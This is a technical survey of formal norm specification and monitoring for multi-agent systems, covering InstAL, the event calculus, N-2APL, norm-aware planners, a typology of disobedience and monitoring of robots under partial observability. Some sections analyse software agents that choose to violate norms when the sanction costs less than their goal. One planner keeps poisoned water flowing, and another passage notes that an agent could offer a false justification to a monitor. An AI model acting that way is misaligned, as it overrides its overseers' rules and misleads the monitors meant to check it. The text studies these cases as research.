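exogenous event deadline;          inst event expire;
violation event late;

fluent settled;     fluent due;
fluent collecting;  fluent fined;
obligation fluent obl(pay(Agent), expire, late);

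deliver  generates bill;
send(A)  generates pay(A);
credit   generates settle;
handover generates assign;
deadline generates expire;

bill   initiates  pow(pay(A)), pow(settle), pow(assign), pow(expire),
                  obl(pay(buyer), expire, late);
bill   terminates pow(bill);
settle initiates  settled;
assign initiates  collecting;
expire initiates  due, perm(assign);
late   initiates  fined;

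initially pow(bill),
          perm(deliver), perm(send(A)), perm(credit),
          perm(handover), perm(deadline),
          perm(bill), perm(pay(A)), perm(settle), perm(expire);
```

The event *handover* is the seller passing the claim to a debt collector, and *assign* is its legal effect. Every event is permitted from the start except *assign*, which becomes permitted when the deadline passes. Each rule with the variable $A$ stands for one rule per agent.

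Suppose the goods arrive, the buyer's parent company sends the money, the seller receives it, and then the deadline passes. The table leaves out permissions.

| Exogenous event | Events that occur with it | Domain fluents afterwards | Obligation afterwards | Powers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | none | none | bill |
| deliver | bill | none | buyer must pay | pay (both agents), settle, assign, expire |
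| send(parent) | pay(parent) | none | buyer must pay | unchanged |
| credit | settle | settled | buyer must pay | unchanged |
| deadline | expire, late | settled, due, fined | none | unchanged |

At the second step, *pay(parent)* occurs with full institutional effect, but the obligation is for *pay(buyer)*, so it stays in the state. At the last step, *expire* occurs while the obligation still holds, which adds *late* to the set of events. The obligation ends because its deadline has come, and *late* starts *fined*, so the buyer is fined even though the parent paid the invoice on time.

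If the buyer had sent the money instead, *pay(buyer)* would have ended the obligation at the second step. The deadline would then have produced no violation, even if the bank had later lost the transfer.

The obligation in this encoding names an institutional event, but it could also name an exogenous one. In the call for tenders in InstAL's *Guide*, a worked example from the project's website, a contractor who registers a bid must then perform the exogenous event *submitBid* before submissions close. That event counts as an actual submission only if the sender has the role of bidder and the submission has power. A contractor who loses the role after registering could therefore meet the obligation with a message that has no effect on the tender. Obliging the institutional event instead would prevent this.

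### Acts without effect and acts without permission

Power and permission are independent. Suppose the buyer sends the money before delivery, so that the trace is *send(buyer), deliver, deadline*. At the first step, *pay(buyer)* is permitted but not empowered, because the power starts only with the bill. As a result, *pay(buyer)* does not occur, there is no violation, and the state does not change. The delivery then creates an obligation to pay, and the deadline produces *late*.

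If the buyer had the power from the start, the payment would take effect before the obligation existed, and the delivery would still create the obligation. The designer also has to record the payment in a fluent, say *paid(A)*, and create the obligation only if *paid(buyer)* does not hold.

If the seller hands the claim to a collector before the deadline, the trace is *deliver, handover*. The event *assign* is empowered but not permitted, so it occurs together with *viol(assign)*. *Collecting* starts to hold, so the collector has the claim even though the seller broke the rules. To fine the seller as well, a designer would add a consequence rule for *viol(assign)*.

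A designer could regiment this ban by withholding the power instead of the permission. The seller could still send the papers to the collector, since exogenous events always have power, but the claim would not change hands. The ISLANDER tool regiments all its norms. As Alechina and colleagues describe it, an ISLANDER institution assigns roles to agents and lays out scenes, the paths that agents in each role must follow. The scene and the role determine what an agent can do at any time, so a monitor has no violations to look for. However, a designer cannot describe an act that takes effect but is still wrong, like the early handover.

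Regimentation also suits prohibitions better than obligations. If an institution withholds the power to leave until an agent repays a loan, the agent cannot leave before then, but it can still stay and never repay.

Nothing in InstAL's semantics links an obligation to a power or a permission. If the designer had left out *pow(pay(A))*, the buyer would have been obliged to do something impossible. Without *perm(pay(A))*, the buyer would have violated a norm whether or not they paid. Such mistakes are easier to make in specifications with several institutions. *InstAL* (Padget, Elakehal and colleagues, 2016) describes work on detecting "strong conflicts", in which one institution obliges an action that another does not permit.

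### Violations that trigger other rules

Because a violation is an event, it can trigger further rules. Cliffe and colleagues illustrate this with two institutions. In the first, an agent that borrows money must pay it back before leaving:

$$\mathit{obl}(\mathit{payback}, \mathit{leave}, \mathit{nonpay}).$$

An agent that leaves without paying also loses the power to pay back, so the loan stays open forever. The second institution enforces the first. In it, *nonpay* counts as a breach of contract, and the breach creates an obligation to punish the agent before the contract is dissolved. If the contract is dissolved first, the violation event *badGov* occurs.

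The example also shows what happens in InstAL when a required event and its deadline occur in the same step. Fining the agent counts as the required punishment. It also counts as paying back the loan, which counts as dissolving the contract, and the dissolution is the deadline. By the definition, a violation needs only the deadline to occur while the obligation is in the state, so *badGov* occurs even though the authority has punished the borrower as required. The paper's diagram of the reachable states lists *badGov* next to the fine. Under the state-based formulas, by contrast, a payment that arrives in the same state as the due date is on time.

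### Questions for an answer-set solver

InstAL's tools translate a specification into answer set programming, a form of logic programming. A solver takes a program and computes its answer sets, which are the consistent sets of atoms that the program's rules support. Each answer set here describes one trace together with all its states. Corapi, Russo and colleagues (2011), in *Normative Design using Inductive Learning*, list the main atoms: *observed* for exogenous events, *occurred* for all events, *holdsat* for fluents, and *initiated* and *terminated* for changes. In this vocabulary, part of the invoice institution looks like this, slightly simplified:

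```
occurred(pay(A),I)   :- occurred(send(A),I), holdsat(pow(pay(A)),I).
occurred(late,I)     :- occurred(expire,I),
                        holdsat(obl(pay(buyer),expire,late),I).
occurred(viol(E),I)  :- occurred(E,I), not evtype(E,viol),
                        not holdsat(perm(E),I).
initiated(settled,I) :- occurred(settle,I).
holdsat(F,J)         :- initiated(F,I), next(I,J).
holdsat(F,J)         :- holdsat(F,I), not terminated(F,I), next(I,J).
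```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and $I$ and $J$ are successive moments. The first rule tests the power of the generated event, *pay*. The corresponding rule in Corapi and colleagues' paper tests the power of the generating event instead. This is probably a slip, because it contradicts both the 2007 definition and their own description.

The simplest question is what follows from a given trace. If the program contains the complete list of exogenous events, it has exactly one answer set, like the one in the table above. According to Corapi and colleagues, the time to compute this answer set grows linearly with the length of the trace.

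Leaving the events open turns the same program into a search. The invoice institution has six exogenous events, counting *send* once for each agent, so there are $6^4 = 1{,}296$ traces of four events. Suppose the designer wants to know which of them end with the invoice both settled and due. This takes two lines, the second of which discards every answer set without the goal:

```
goal :- holdsat(settled,I), holdsat(due,I), final(I).
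:- not goal.
```

Forty traces remain. A third line removes all traces with a violation event:

```
:- occurred(E,I), evtype(E,viol).
```

Only three traces are left:

```
deliver, send(buyer), credit, deadline
deliver, send(buyer), deadline, credit
deliver, credit, send(buyer), deadline
```

In the second trace the money arrives after the deadline. The buyer met the obligation by sending it in time, although the clause "the invoice must be settled by the deadline" would be broken. In the third trace the money arrives before the buyer sends any, perhaps because the parent company has paid in cash, but the buyer still pays to avoid the fine. A designer who dislikes these results can add a second obligation, that *settle* must occur before *expire*, or let any agent's payment discharge the first.

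The search problem is NP-complete when events are missing, and Padget and colleagues warn that the number of answer sets can grow exponentially. The designer must also fix the maximum trace length in advance, so finding no bad trace up to length ten does not rule out one of length eleven. The PSPACE result for the state-based norms is not directly comparable because it concerns infinite runs and formulas with nested choices.

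Cliffe and colleagues searched the loan example in this way for traces on which a loan is never repaid. They found one with the borrowing institution alone, in which the agent borrows and leaves, but none up to the search length once they added the enforcing institution. In the combined system, however, an agent that has left repays only through the fine, which is an exogenous event that somebody has to impose. By the definitions, a trace on which nobody imposes it would leave the loan open, so the search presumably excluded such traces. Their result shows that the rules provide a remedy, but it doesn't establish that anyone will impose the fine.

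Designers who do not want to write logic programs can use InstQL, a query language for InstAL models (Hopton, Cliffe and colleagues, 2010). Corapi and colleagues use a learning program to propose corrections to a specification. The designer supplies use cases, each with a trace and its expected outcome. For the buyer who pays in advance, a use case could be the trace *send(buyer), deliver, deadline* with the outcome that *late* does not occur. If the specification fails the use case, the program looks for the smallest revision that passes, counting each added or deleted condition, added fact or deleted rule as one change. The designer still has to judge the proposal, because a small change can fix one use case but give wrong results in a situation that no use case covers.

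### Monitoring one event at a time

The same program can monitor a running system. Padget and colleagues describe a component that receives each exogenous event, computes the next state and passes any new obligations to the agents, which can then decide whether to comply. An agent can also query the component in advance, for example to check whether a planned sequence of actions would cause a violation. In a talk, Padget (2019) called this kind of use "normative reasoning as a service".

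Such a monitor needs no record of past events, because the current set of fluents contains everything the rules depend on. The obligation fluent serves as the one bit of memory that a state-based norm with a deadline requires. It is present from when the norm is detached until the required event or the deadline occurs. However, the monitor must receive every relevant exogenous event in the right order. If it misses *send(buyer)*, the obligation stays in the state and the monitor will report a violation that never happened.

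Like the state-based norms, InstAL has no clock, so an outside program must send an event when a period such as seven days is over. As a substitute, the *Guide* has a rule by which a submitted bid generates the deadline for its receipt two steps later. But each step is one event, regardless of how much time passes. In a busy tender, other contractors' bids could take up both steps within a second, and the office would miss the deadline before it had a chance to send the receipt.

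### Power and obligation in the event calculus

The event calculus, a logic by Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot, attaches a time to each event. Its central rule is that a fluent holds at a given time if an earlier event started it and no event has ended it since. Alexander Artikis, Sergot and Jeremy Pitt used it to specify systems with norms. In *Engineering Norm-Governed Systems* (2010), Artikis and Pitt explain the approach using a committee's voting procedure as an example.

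The chair of the committee has the power to close a ballot while voting is under way, but has permission to do so only when more than ten units of time have passed since the ballot opened. If the chair closes it too early, the ballot still closes, but the chair incurs a sanction. The seller's early handover works the same way, except that here the sanction leads to a penalty only if a member objects, as in the rules of order that the example follows.

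Power works slightly differently here than in InstAL. Each rule about the effects of an action includes the power as a condition, so an agent without the power to vote can perform the action *vote*, but the count does not change. In InstAL, a separate institutional event fails to occur when the agent lacks the power. The powers here also depend on the state. A member has the power to vote whenever a ballot is open and the member is a voter, is not the chair and has not yet voted. If a member withdraws a vote, the power returns without any rule to restore it. In the InstAL invoice, only events start or end powers.

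Obligations in Artikis's voting example have no deadline. When a ballot has closed with more votes for than against, the chair is obliged to declare the motion carried, and the obligation lasts as long as those facts hold. Someone still has to decide when a silent chair has violated it. Cliffe and colleagues contrast this with InstAL, where obligations have deadlines and missing one leads to a violation event. They also say that InstAL focuses on events rather than states, and that modelling institutions was apparently not Artikis's goal.

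The event calculus itself can handle deadlines and measure them in clock time. In *Run-time Verification of MSMAS Norms Using Event Calculus* (Elakehal, Montali and Padget, 2014), one norm requires a system to enrol a user between 10 and 50 units of time after collecting the user's data. Each collection creates a new instance of the norm, which is pending until the system enrols the user or the window ends. Enrolling the user after 5 units violates the norm, as does not enrolling the user within 50.

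### Rules that match an act to a deadline

T-NORM, the model in *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions*, also uses clock time, but leaves out power, which the paper lists as future work. Its main example is a traffic rule: anyone who enters the restricted zone of Milan between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. must pay 6 euros within 24 hours. In outline, the norm reads:

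```
ON      a vehicle enters the zone between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m.
THEN    compute the deadline and create a duty for the owner
        ON     a payment of 6 euros to Milan for this entry
        BEFORE the deadline
        THEN   the owner has fulfilled the duty
        ELSE   the owner has violated it
```

The framework translates every norm into three production rules, which are instructions of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". One creates the duty when a vehicle enters, one records the fulfilment when a matching payment arrives in time, and one records the violation if the deadline passes first. A driver who enters on three days has three duties, each with its own deadline, and a payment counts only towards the entry it refers to.

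A prohibition has the same form as an obligation, but with the outcomes exchanged, so a matching act before the deadline is a violation. For example, Italian libraries may not lend a DVD until two years after its release. The paper argues that such a rule is not simply an obligation to refrain, because one act fulfils an obligation, but not lending once does not fulfil the prohibition.

T-NORM also reasons about descriptions of actions. If one kind of action implies another, a ban on the second automatically covers the first. For example, playing an audio file implies using it, so a ban on using the file also bans playing it. In InstAL, the designer would have to write a generation rule for this. Exceptions in T-NORM are separate rules with higher priority, so the city can exempt ambulances without rewriting a norm that drivers are relying on.

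The paper states that the agent who performs the regulated action also bears the duty. In the printed formal rule for the Milan norm, however, the payer and the vehicle's owner are two different variables, and no condition makes them equal. Read literally, the rule lets anyone's payment fulfil the owner's duty, provided that it is for the right entry. This is probably the better rule for a city that wants to collect its 6 euros. If the buyer's invoice norm had the same form, the parent company's payment would fulfil it.

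### Who acted, in what order and how often

These formalisms make it easy to require a particular act of a particular agent. The agent's name is part of the event, so distinguishing the buyer from the parent company takes no extra fluent. Order is also easy to express, because an obligation in InstAL requires one event to occur before another. Powers can impose longer sequences. In the tender example, publishing the call gives contractors the power to register a bid, and registering gives them the power to submit it.

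Repeated acts are also easy to tell apart. Suppose that at noon a rule withdraws a robot's permission to enter a room. If the robot then enters three times, it causes three violation events. Requiring an act several times takes more work, because the first occurrence ends the obligation. The designer has to count the occurrences and create a new obligation after each one. In the tender example, a chain of fluents counts the bids received, with one fluent for each number.

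Norms about results are harder to express. To require that the invoice be settled, by whatever means, the designer can make the event *settle* obligatory instead of *pay(buyer)*. The designer then needs rules that generate *settle* for every way of settling the invoice, including cash, a set-off against another debt and a waiver by the seller. If the designer forgets one, a buyer who settles that way is fined. An invoice that is already settled when the obligation begins is also a problem, because *settle* would have to occur again. Under the state-based norm, such an invoice is compliant immediately.

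In later versions of InstAL, Padget and colleagues allow an obligation to name a condition on the state instead of an event, for example that a decision on a bid has been made by the due date. ESI, a variant of InstAL, also adds explicit prohibitions.

Requiring a condition to stay true is also awkward. Withdrawing the permission to enter, like any ban on entering, does not cover a robot that is already inside or one that a person carries in. To keep the room empty, the designer must forbid every event that could put the robot there, and must oblige the robot to leave if it is inside at noon.

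InstAL does offer a fluent that holds whenever a given condition holds. In the tender example, *violated(Agent)* holds while an agent is both a bidder and the one who requested the bids. A similar fluent could show that the robot is in the room when it should not be. But this fluent only describes the state, and InstAL needs an event to trigger a fine. If the robot sits still and nothing else happens, no rule applies. The designer would have to add a regular clock signal as an exogenous event and count each signal as a violation while the robot is inside. The number of fines would then again depend on how finely time is divided.

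## Two agents planning under norms

An institution can check for violations after an agent has acted, but the agent has to choose its actions in advance, and it may decide that a violation is worth the sanction. How it chooses depends on whether the norm is about a condition or an act. For example, agents written in the language N-2APL receive norms about conditions, while the planner that Zohreh Shams, Marina De Vos, Julian Padget and Wamberto Vasconcelos describe in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* receives norms about acts.

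### Turning an obligation into a goal

*Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents N-2APL, a language for programming agents that weigh norms against their own goals. A program contains the agent's beliefs, its goals and rules that each give a plan for reaching a certain goal in certain circumstances. Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues, in *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, implemented N-2APL and connected it to 2OPL, a language for programming the institution. 2OPL's norms are conditional and state-based, with deadlines and sanctions. When a norm's trigger becomes true, the institution writes the new obligation or prohibition into a shared data store, which notifies the agent.

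Suppose a buyer receives an obligation to have an invoice settled within seven days. It adopts *settled* as a goal with that deadline and looks for a rule that achieves it. In simplified notation, the program might contain:

```
obligation(buyer, settled, day 7, fine)     (from the institution)
settled : day 7                             (the goal the buyer adopts)

settled <- funds      | { transfer }    : 2 days
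settled <- no funds   | { ask_parent }  : 4 days
```

Either plan meets the obligation, so a buyer without money can ask its parent company to pay. But an N-2APL agent can choose only among the plans its programmer wrote, and this buyer has none for asking the seller to waive the debt.

The goal's priority comes from the sanction. Alechina and colleagues assume only that the agent wants to avoid the fine, not that it wants the invoice settled. The programmer ranks all goals and sanctions on one scale. A "social" agent ranks every obligation above its own goals, and a "selfish" one does the reverse. Ranks can't be added up, so the agent prefers one higher-ranked goal to any number of lower-ranked ones. According to Alechina and colleagues, deliberation becomes intractable without this assumption.

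The agent then has to fit its plans into the available time. A plan can meet its deadline if

$$\text{next start} + \text{time needed} - \text{time already spent} \le \text{deadline}.$$

The paper's example is a researcher who has agreed to review papers for a conference and goes on a blacklist if the reviews are late. Suppose it is noon, two reviews are due at five o'clock, and each takes three hours. Reviewing requires undivided attention, so the programmer marks both plans as atomic, meaning they cannot run at the same time. Eating a sandwich on the train can run alongside either of them. The first review would end at three and the second at six, an hour late. The agent keeps the review that carries the worse sanction for lateness and drops the other.

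An N-2APL agent also drops any plan that can no longer meet its deadline, because the sanction is then certain and continuing would gain nothing. For example, a buyer that misses the seventh-day deadline stops trying to pay.

### Checking plans against a forbidden condition

The agent keeps prohibitions in a separate list instead of adopting them as goals, and compares them with the expected effects of each plan. The programmer has to declare these effects action by action. A plan violates a prohibition on $p$ if $p$ is among the declared effects of its actions. The agent then compares the rank of the sanction with the rank of the goal that the plan serves.

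This is a simple way of looking ahead, which a ban on a condition requires. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, point out that ordinary BDI platforms cannot look ahead. They instead ban the act that leads to the condition. For example, "you must not be on the train without a ticket" becomes "you must not board the train without a ticket". They concede that the two rules are not equivalent. A passenger whose ticket expires during the journey breaks the first rule but not the second.

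N-2APL's comparison also has a gap when the robot is already in a room as a ban on being there takes effect. The agent tests whether a plan would make the forbidden condition true. Staying put and recharging would not make *inside* true, because it already is, so the robot detects no conflict between that plan and the ban. The 2OPL institution, however, tests whether the condition holds, so it records a violation. The agent's treatment of prohibitions does not give it the goal of leaving.

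N-2APL also restricts the norms themselves. Prohibitions never expire, so a programmer cannot write a ban that lasts only until evening. The programmer must also know in advance how long every plan takes.

### A truck and its pursuers in GeoSense

Dybalova and colleagues tried out the combined system on GeoSense, a game that people normally play outdoors with GPS phones. A virtual truck carries radioactive waste through a park. Pursuers cannot see it on their map and try to locate it by taking radiation readings. A coordinator directs a pursuer to a promising spot by placing a virtual coin there. For this version, Dybalova and colleagues replaced the human players with software agents and rewrote the game's rules as norms. Two of them are, in outline:

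```
a coin for pursuer P lies at (X,Y):
    obligation:   P has a reading at (X,Y) within 15 seconds
    sanction:     P loses 300 points

location (X,Y) is forbidden:
    prohibition:  the truck is at (X,Y)
    sanction:     the truck loses 500 points
```

The pursuer must bring about a fact, which it can do only by taking a reading at that spot. Its only choice is how to get there.

The truck starts at (19,19) with 1,000 points and has two goals of its own, to reach (2,2) within two minutes and to drop some of its waste within one minute. Its program gives reaching (2,2) priority 3, avoiding the loss of 500 points priority 4, and dropping waste priority 5, where a lower number means more important. The truck will therefore cross a forbidden area if that is the only way to reach (2,2), but not to drop waste.

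Because the priorities are ranks, the size of the loss makes no difference. The truck would take a route through three forbidden locations even though it would violate three prohibitions and lose 1,500 points, more than it has. To weigh the sanction, the truck also has to know which locations the route passes through. Its plan for reaching (2,2) is the single action *moveTo*, and the printed program does not list that action's effects. If a programmer listed only the final position, the truck would drive through forbidden locations without weighing the sanction.

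The pursuer's norm is triggered by a lasting condition, the presence of a coin, combined with the current time. Read literally, the trigger becomes true again every second with a new clock value, and each time it creates another obligation with a later deadline. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013), in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, call this "deadline shifting". In their example, everyone must leave a building within ten minutes if the alarm rings. If the alarm keeps ringing, the deadline should not move, but if someone announces over a loudspeaker that everyone has ten minutes to leave and repeats this two minutes later, it arguably should. They let the designer specify which norms block later applications and which cancel earlier ones. The problem mostly disappears when the trigger is an event, since the alarm starts ringing only once.

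GeoSense shows that the parts of the system can work together, but Dybalova and colleagues report no results of play.

### Planning around a named act

The planner of Shams and colleagues uses events as triggers. Each norm is a tuple

$$n = \langle m,\ a_{con},\ a_{sub},\ dl,\ c \rangle,$$

where $m$ is $o$ for an obligation or $f$ for a prohibition, $a_{con}$ is the action that triggers the norm, $a_{sub}$ is the action that the norm regulates, $dl$ is the time limit and $c$ is the cost of a violation. Actions take time. If the triggering action starts at time $t$ and lasts $\delta$ units, the compliance period is

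$$[\,t+\delta,\ t+\delta+dl\,),$$

so it begins when the triggering action ends and excludes the deadline itself.

The paper's example is an agent that plans the response to an earthquake. One norm is $\langle f, \mathit{detectShock}, \mathit{buildShelter}, 3, 5\rangle$, which forbids building a shelter within 3 time units of detecting shocks, with a penalty of 5 for violations. If the detection starts at time 3 and lasts 1 unit, the norm applies during $[4,7)$. A plan that starts building at 4, 5 or 6 violates the norm, and one that starts at 7 complies. An obligation reverses these outcomes, so a plan complies if it starts the named action within the period.

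Shams and colleagues also allow a second reading, in which an action counts only if it both starts and ends within the period. This suits an obligation to have the main road blocked in time, because blocking has no effect until it is finished. But it would make the shelter norm useless. Building a shelter takes 4 units and the period is only 3, so no plan could violate the ban.

Each occurrence of the triggering action creates a new instance of the norm with its own compliance period and cost. A regulated act is not tied to a particular instance, so if two compliance periods overlap, one act during the overlap fulfils both obligations.

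Unlike its norms, the planner's goals are conditions. A goal lists the facts that must hold together and has a value. The agent considers every sequence of actions that achieves at least one goal, using answer set programming to generate them, and ranks each plan $\pi$ by

$$\mathit{Utility}(\pi) = \sum_{\text{goals achieved}} v(g)\ -\ \sum_{\text{norms violated}} c(n).$$

In the earthquake example, running a hospital is worth 25 and requires medics, medicines and water. Organising a camp for survivors is worth 18. A second norm, $\langle o, \mathit{detectPoison}, \mathit{stopWater}, 2, 10\rangle$, requires the agent to stop distributing water within 2 units of detecting poison in it, at a cost of 10.

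To keep the calculation small, suppose detection starts at time 0 and lasts 1 unit, so the agent must begin stopping the water at time 1 or 2. Suppose also that stopping it takes 1 unit and is irreversible. A convoy can bring medics and medicines by time 5, and the camp succeeds in any case.

| Plan | Supplies arrive | Agent stops the water | Goals achieved | Norm | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
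| Convoy, water off | 5 | from 2 to 3 | camp | complies | 18 |
| Convoy, water on | 5 | never | camp, hospital | violates | 18 + 25 − 10 = 33 |
| Helicopter, water off | 2 | from 2 to 3 | camp, hospital | complies | 18 + 25 = 43 |

With only a convoy available, the agent leaves the water on and violates the norm. It would comply if the penalty for violation were more than 25, the value of the hospital. The norm exists because poisoned water is harmful, but the agent's calculation includes that harm only as a penalty of 10.

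The third plan is available if a helicopter can deliver the supplies by time 2. It has the highest utility because a goal counts as achieved if its conditions all hold in a single state. The hospital has medics, medicines and water at time 2, so the goal is achieved even though the hospital has no water at time 3. A designer who wants the hospital to keep running would need a different kind of goal.

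Violation penalties are numeric and add up, so four violations at 10 each outweigh a goal worth 25. An N-2APL agent that ranked the goal above the sanction would instead accept any number of violations to achieve it.

### The effect on the agent's choice

Suppose an earthquake has broken the water main before anyone detects the poison, so no water is flowing. A state-based obligation that the water be off is already met. But the norm in Shams's planner names the action *stopWater*, so the agent must still perform it within the period or lose 10. If running water is a precondition of the action, the agent cannot comply.

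Prohibitions differ in a similar way. Under the ban on *buildShelter*, the agent could still put up tents if the designer has defined that as a separate action, though tents may be just as dangerous during an aftershock. A ban on the condition "there is a shelter" would cover both actions, but the agent would have to know that putting up tents creates a shelter.

Winikoff and colleagues show how easily a designer can slip from one kind of norm to the other. They convert each norm into a small tree of plans with a complying branch and a violating branch. If the norm requires an act, the complying branch contains that act. If it requires a condition, the complying branch contains a goal, which the programmer must supply plans to achieve. Their example norm requires passengers to "have a valid ticket", which is a condition, but they later treat it as the act of buying one. As drawn, the tree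 means a passenger who already has a ticket must either buy another or take the violating branch. If the complying branch instead contained the goal of having a ticket, the programmer could add a plan that does nothing when the passenger already has one.

Conflicts between norms are easier to find when the norms apply to actions rather than conditions. For Shams and colleagues, two obligations conflict if they require incompatible actions in overlapping periods, and an obligation conflicts with a prohibition if it requires an action that the prohibition forbids in an overlapping period. The agent can check this from the norms and the descriptions of the actions. Two required conditions may be compatible and still conflict because every plan for achieving one undoes the other. The agent can discover this only by examining plans.

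The N-2APL agent searches less than Shams's planner, even though its norms leave the means open, because it selects from ready-made plans while the planner searches all sequences of actions for ways to achieve its goals. Comparing the two systems therefore does not cleanly measure how much reasoning each kind of norm requires. *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) provides better evidence. It restricts its method to norms about acts, because achieving a state can take several actions, and other norms may constrain each of them.

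### Complying at every step of an infinite run

Both programs may choose to violate a norm. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) studies whether an agent that adopts new norms while running can always comply once it has decided to. Shams and colleagues assume that every deadline falls before the plan ends. But a care robot may have to go on complying indefinitely, so van Riemsdijk and colleagues evaluate infinite runs.

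Their norms are temporal formulas such as "if the family enters, the robot must leave in the next step". The trigger can be a condition or an act, but the norm always requires or forbids acts. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. If its original program offers an action that satisfies all the norms, it takes that action.
2. Otherwise it takes any other possible action that satisfies the norms, including *wait*, which leaves the environment unchanged.
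3. If there is none, it stops.

Every agent built this way is weakly compliant, meaning that all its steps other than stopping satisfy the norms. This is a low standard. Suppose the family wants the robot to leave as soon as they enter, and a physician wants it to hold a device as soon as she asks. If both happen at once, the robot can only stop. It is still weakly compliant, although it has neither left nor held the device. Strong compliance requires every step of every infinite run to satisfy the norms, with no exemption for stopping.

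No method can guarantee strong compliance for every agent and every set of norms. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that an agent is strongly compliant exactly when none of its runs reaches a state of conflict, in which every way of continuing fails for one of three reasons:

- The norms require an action that the agent cannot perform.
- One norm requires an action that another forbids.
- The norms require two different actions in the same step.

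The agent looks only one step ahead, which saves computation but can lead it into an avoidable conflict. Suppose one norm requires a robot to ring a bell right after entering a corridor, and another forbids ringing it at night. A robot that enters at night must then break one of the norms, though it could have complied with both by staying outside.

Some sets of norms are safe for any agent. A set that only forbids acts in the next step is safe because the agent can always wait. A set that only requires acts is safe if each trigger guarantees that the act is possible and no two triggers can hold together. Norms of the form "do $a$ before $b$" are also safe, but an agent can comply by waiting forever and never doing $b$.

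These guarantees do not hold for norms about conditions. A robot already inside a forbidden room violates such a norm by waiting, and a robot outside complies by waiting only if nobody carries it in. In the framework, only the agent's own actions change the state, so the robot cannot be carried in. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues leave the effects of the environment and of other agents to later work.

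### Reasons that a monitor cannot see

A violation alone does not reveal why an agent broke a norm. *Disobedience in normative multi-agent systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines disobedience as intentional violation and distinguishes four types. In three of its examples, a driverless car breaks the speed limit, and a speed camera would record the same violation each time. One car speeds on an empty road to save time, another has a passenger with a medical emergency, and a third always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines don't matter to the rich.

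Slavkovik and colleagues therefore separate the detection of a violation from its classification. The institution first compares the observed behaviour with the norms in force. It then considers any reasons that the agent offers, together with the evidence, and chooses a response:

| Type | What marks it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | the default if no other type fits | sanction, and an audit of the monitoring |
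| Exception | a justification that the institution accepts | violation recorded, sanction waived or reduced |
| Civil disobedience | open protest against the rule, readiness to accept the sanction | sanction, and a record for those who review the rules |
| Trolling | open violation without reasons, in order to be sanctioned | sanction, no influence on reform of the rules |

Unintentional violations form a separate class and usually receive a milder response. The rules for waiving sanctions belong to an enforcement policy separate from the norms, so a violation such as the emergency taxi's speeding stays on the record even if its sanction is waived.

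The GeoSense truck's detour through a forbidden area would count as direct disobedience, since the truck accepts the loss of points to reach its goal. The plan that keeps the water on for the hospital might qualify as an exception. If the agent could rely on a waiver, the effective penalty for that violation would fall from 10 to 0, and the plan's utility would rise from 33 to 43, the same as the helicopter plan's. Enforcement policy therefore influences which plans agents choose as well as the penalties they receive.

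For the agent's own decision, Slavkovik and colleagues propose comparing options in pairs rather than reducing everything to one sum. The agent gives each reason two weights, one for how strongly it supports an option and one for how strongly it counts against the alternative. An option is acceptable if the support for it at least equals the weight against it, and required if the weight against the alternative exceeds the support for that alternative.

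In the paper's example, an agent considers openly posting images that promote breastfeeding and breast self-examination on a platform that bans nudity. Compared with obeying, open protest has a support of 8 against an opposing weight of 3, so it is acceptable. The weight against obeying is 5 and the support for obeying is 4, so protest is also required. The same two tests favor open protest over posting the images covertly, by 6 to 4 and 4 to 3. The numbers are illustrative, and the last three comparisons depend on margins of one or two points. The paper does not explain how an agent should set these weights.

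The proposal is conceptual, with no implementation or experiment. It assumes that the institution classifies correctly and that agents can give reasons for what they did. The institution checks that a justification is relevant, fits the agent's account and does not contradict reliable evidence. But an agent that knows which justifications succeed could offer one that did not influence its decision. An honest report from Shams's planner would contain only two numbers, 25 for the hospital and 10 for the violation. The institution would still have to judge whether keeping the hospital open justified leaving poisoned water running.

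## Monitoring robots whose actions are partly unseen

An institution can respond only to violations that its monitor detects. A monitor rarely observes everything, because cameras cost money and some acts happen out of reach. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, by Natalia Criado and Jose Such, gives the example of black-market deals, which the authorities cannot watch, although they can detect the money laundering that follows. The paper's method also infers actions from their effects, using the monitor's information about the states before and after a step to work out what the agents must have done in between.

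In the paper's example, three robots serve six offices, *a* to *f*, and each robot moves to a neighbouring office at every step. To avoid collisions, a norm forbids a robot to move into an office that another robot occupies:

$$\langle \mathcal{P},\ \mathit{in}(R_1, L_2),\ \mathit{move}(R_2, L_1, L_2)\rangle$$

The letter $\mathcal{P}$ stands for prohibition, $\mathit{in}(R_1, L_2)$ is the triggering condition, and the move is the forbidden act. The condition refers to the state before the move, so a robot breaks the norm even if the other robot leaves the office during the same step.

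### What an action requires and what it changes

The monitor has a description of every action that the agents can perform:

```
move(R, O1, O2)
  precondition:          R is in O1, and a corridor leads from O1 to O2
  concurrent condition:  none
  postcondition:         R is no longer in O1, and R is in O2
```

A concurrent condition lists actions that other agents must or must not perform at the same time. For example, lifting a table might require a second robot to lift too. A joint action assigns one action to every agent. It is consistent if no preconditions contradict each other, no postconditions contradict each other, and every concurrent condition holds. Criado and Such also assume that each action has a fixed outcome and that only the agents' actions change the state.

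The monitor keeps a partial state, a list of facts known to be true or false, and treats everything else as unknown. Each observed action adds facts about the states before and after it. If a camera shows a robot going from *a* to *b*, the robot was in *a* before the step and in *b* after it. Later observations therefore help establish what happened in earlier steps, so the monitor waits for the next step's observations before it judges a step.

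### Explaining the unseen moves

At the start, r1 is in *a*, r2 is in *d* and r3 is in *e*, and the monitor has this information. Cameras cover only the corridors between *a* and *b*, *b* and *c*, and *b* and *f*.

| Robot | First step | On camera | Second step | On camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | *a* to *b* | yes | *b* to *c* | yes |
| r2 | *d* to *a* | no | *a* to *e* | no |
| r3 | *e* to *a* | no | *a* to *b* | yes |

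In the first step, r2 and r3 both move into *a*, where r1 was at the start, so both break the norm. A monitor that considers only the moves on camera detects neither violation.

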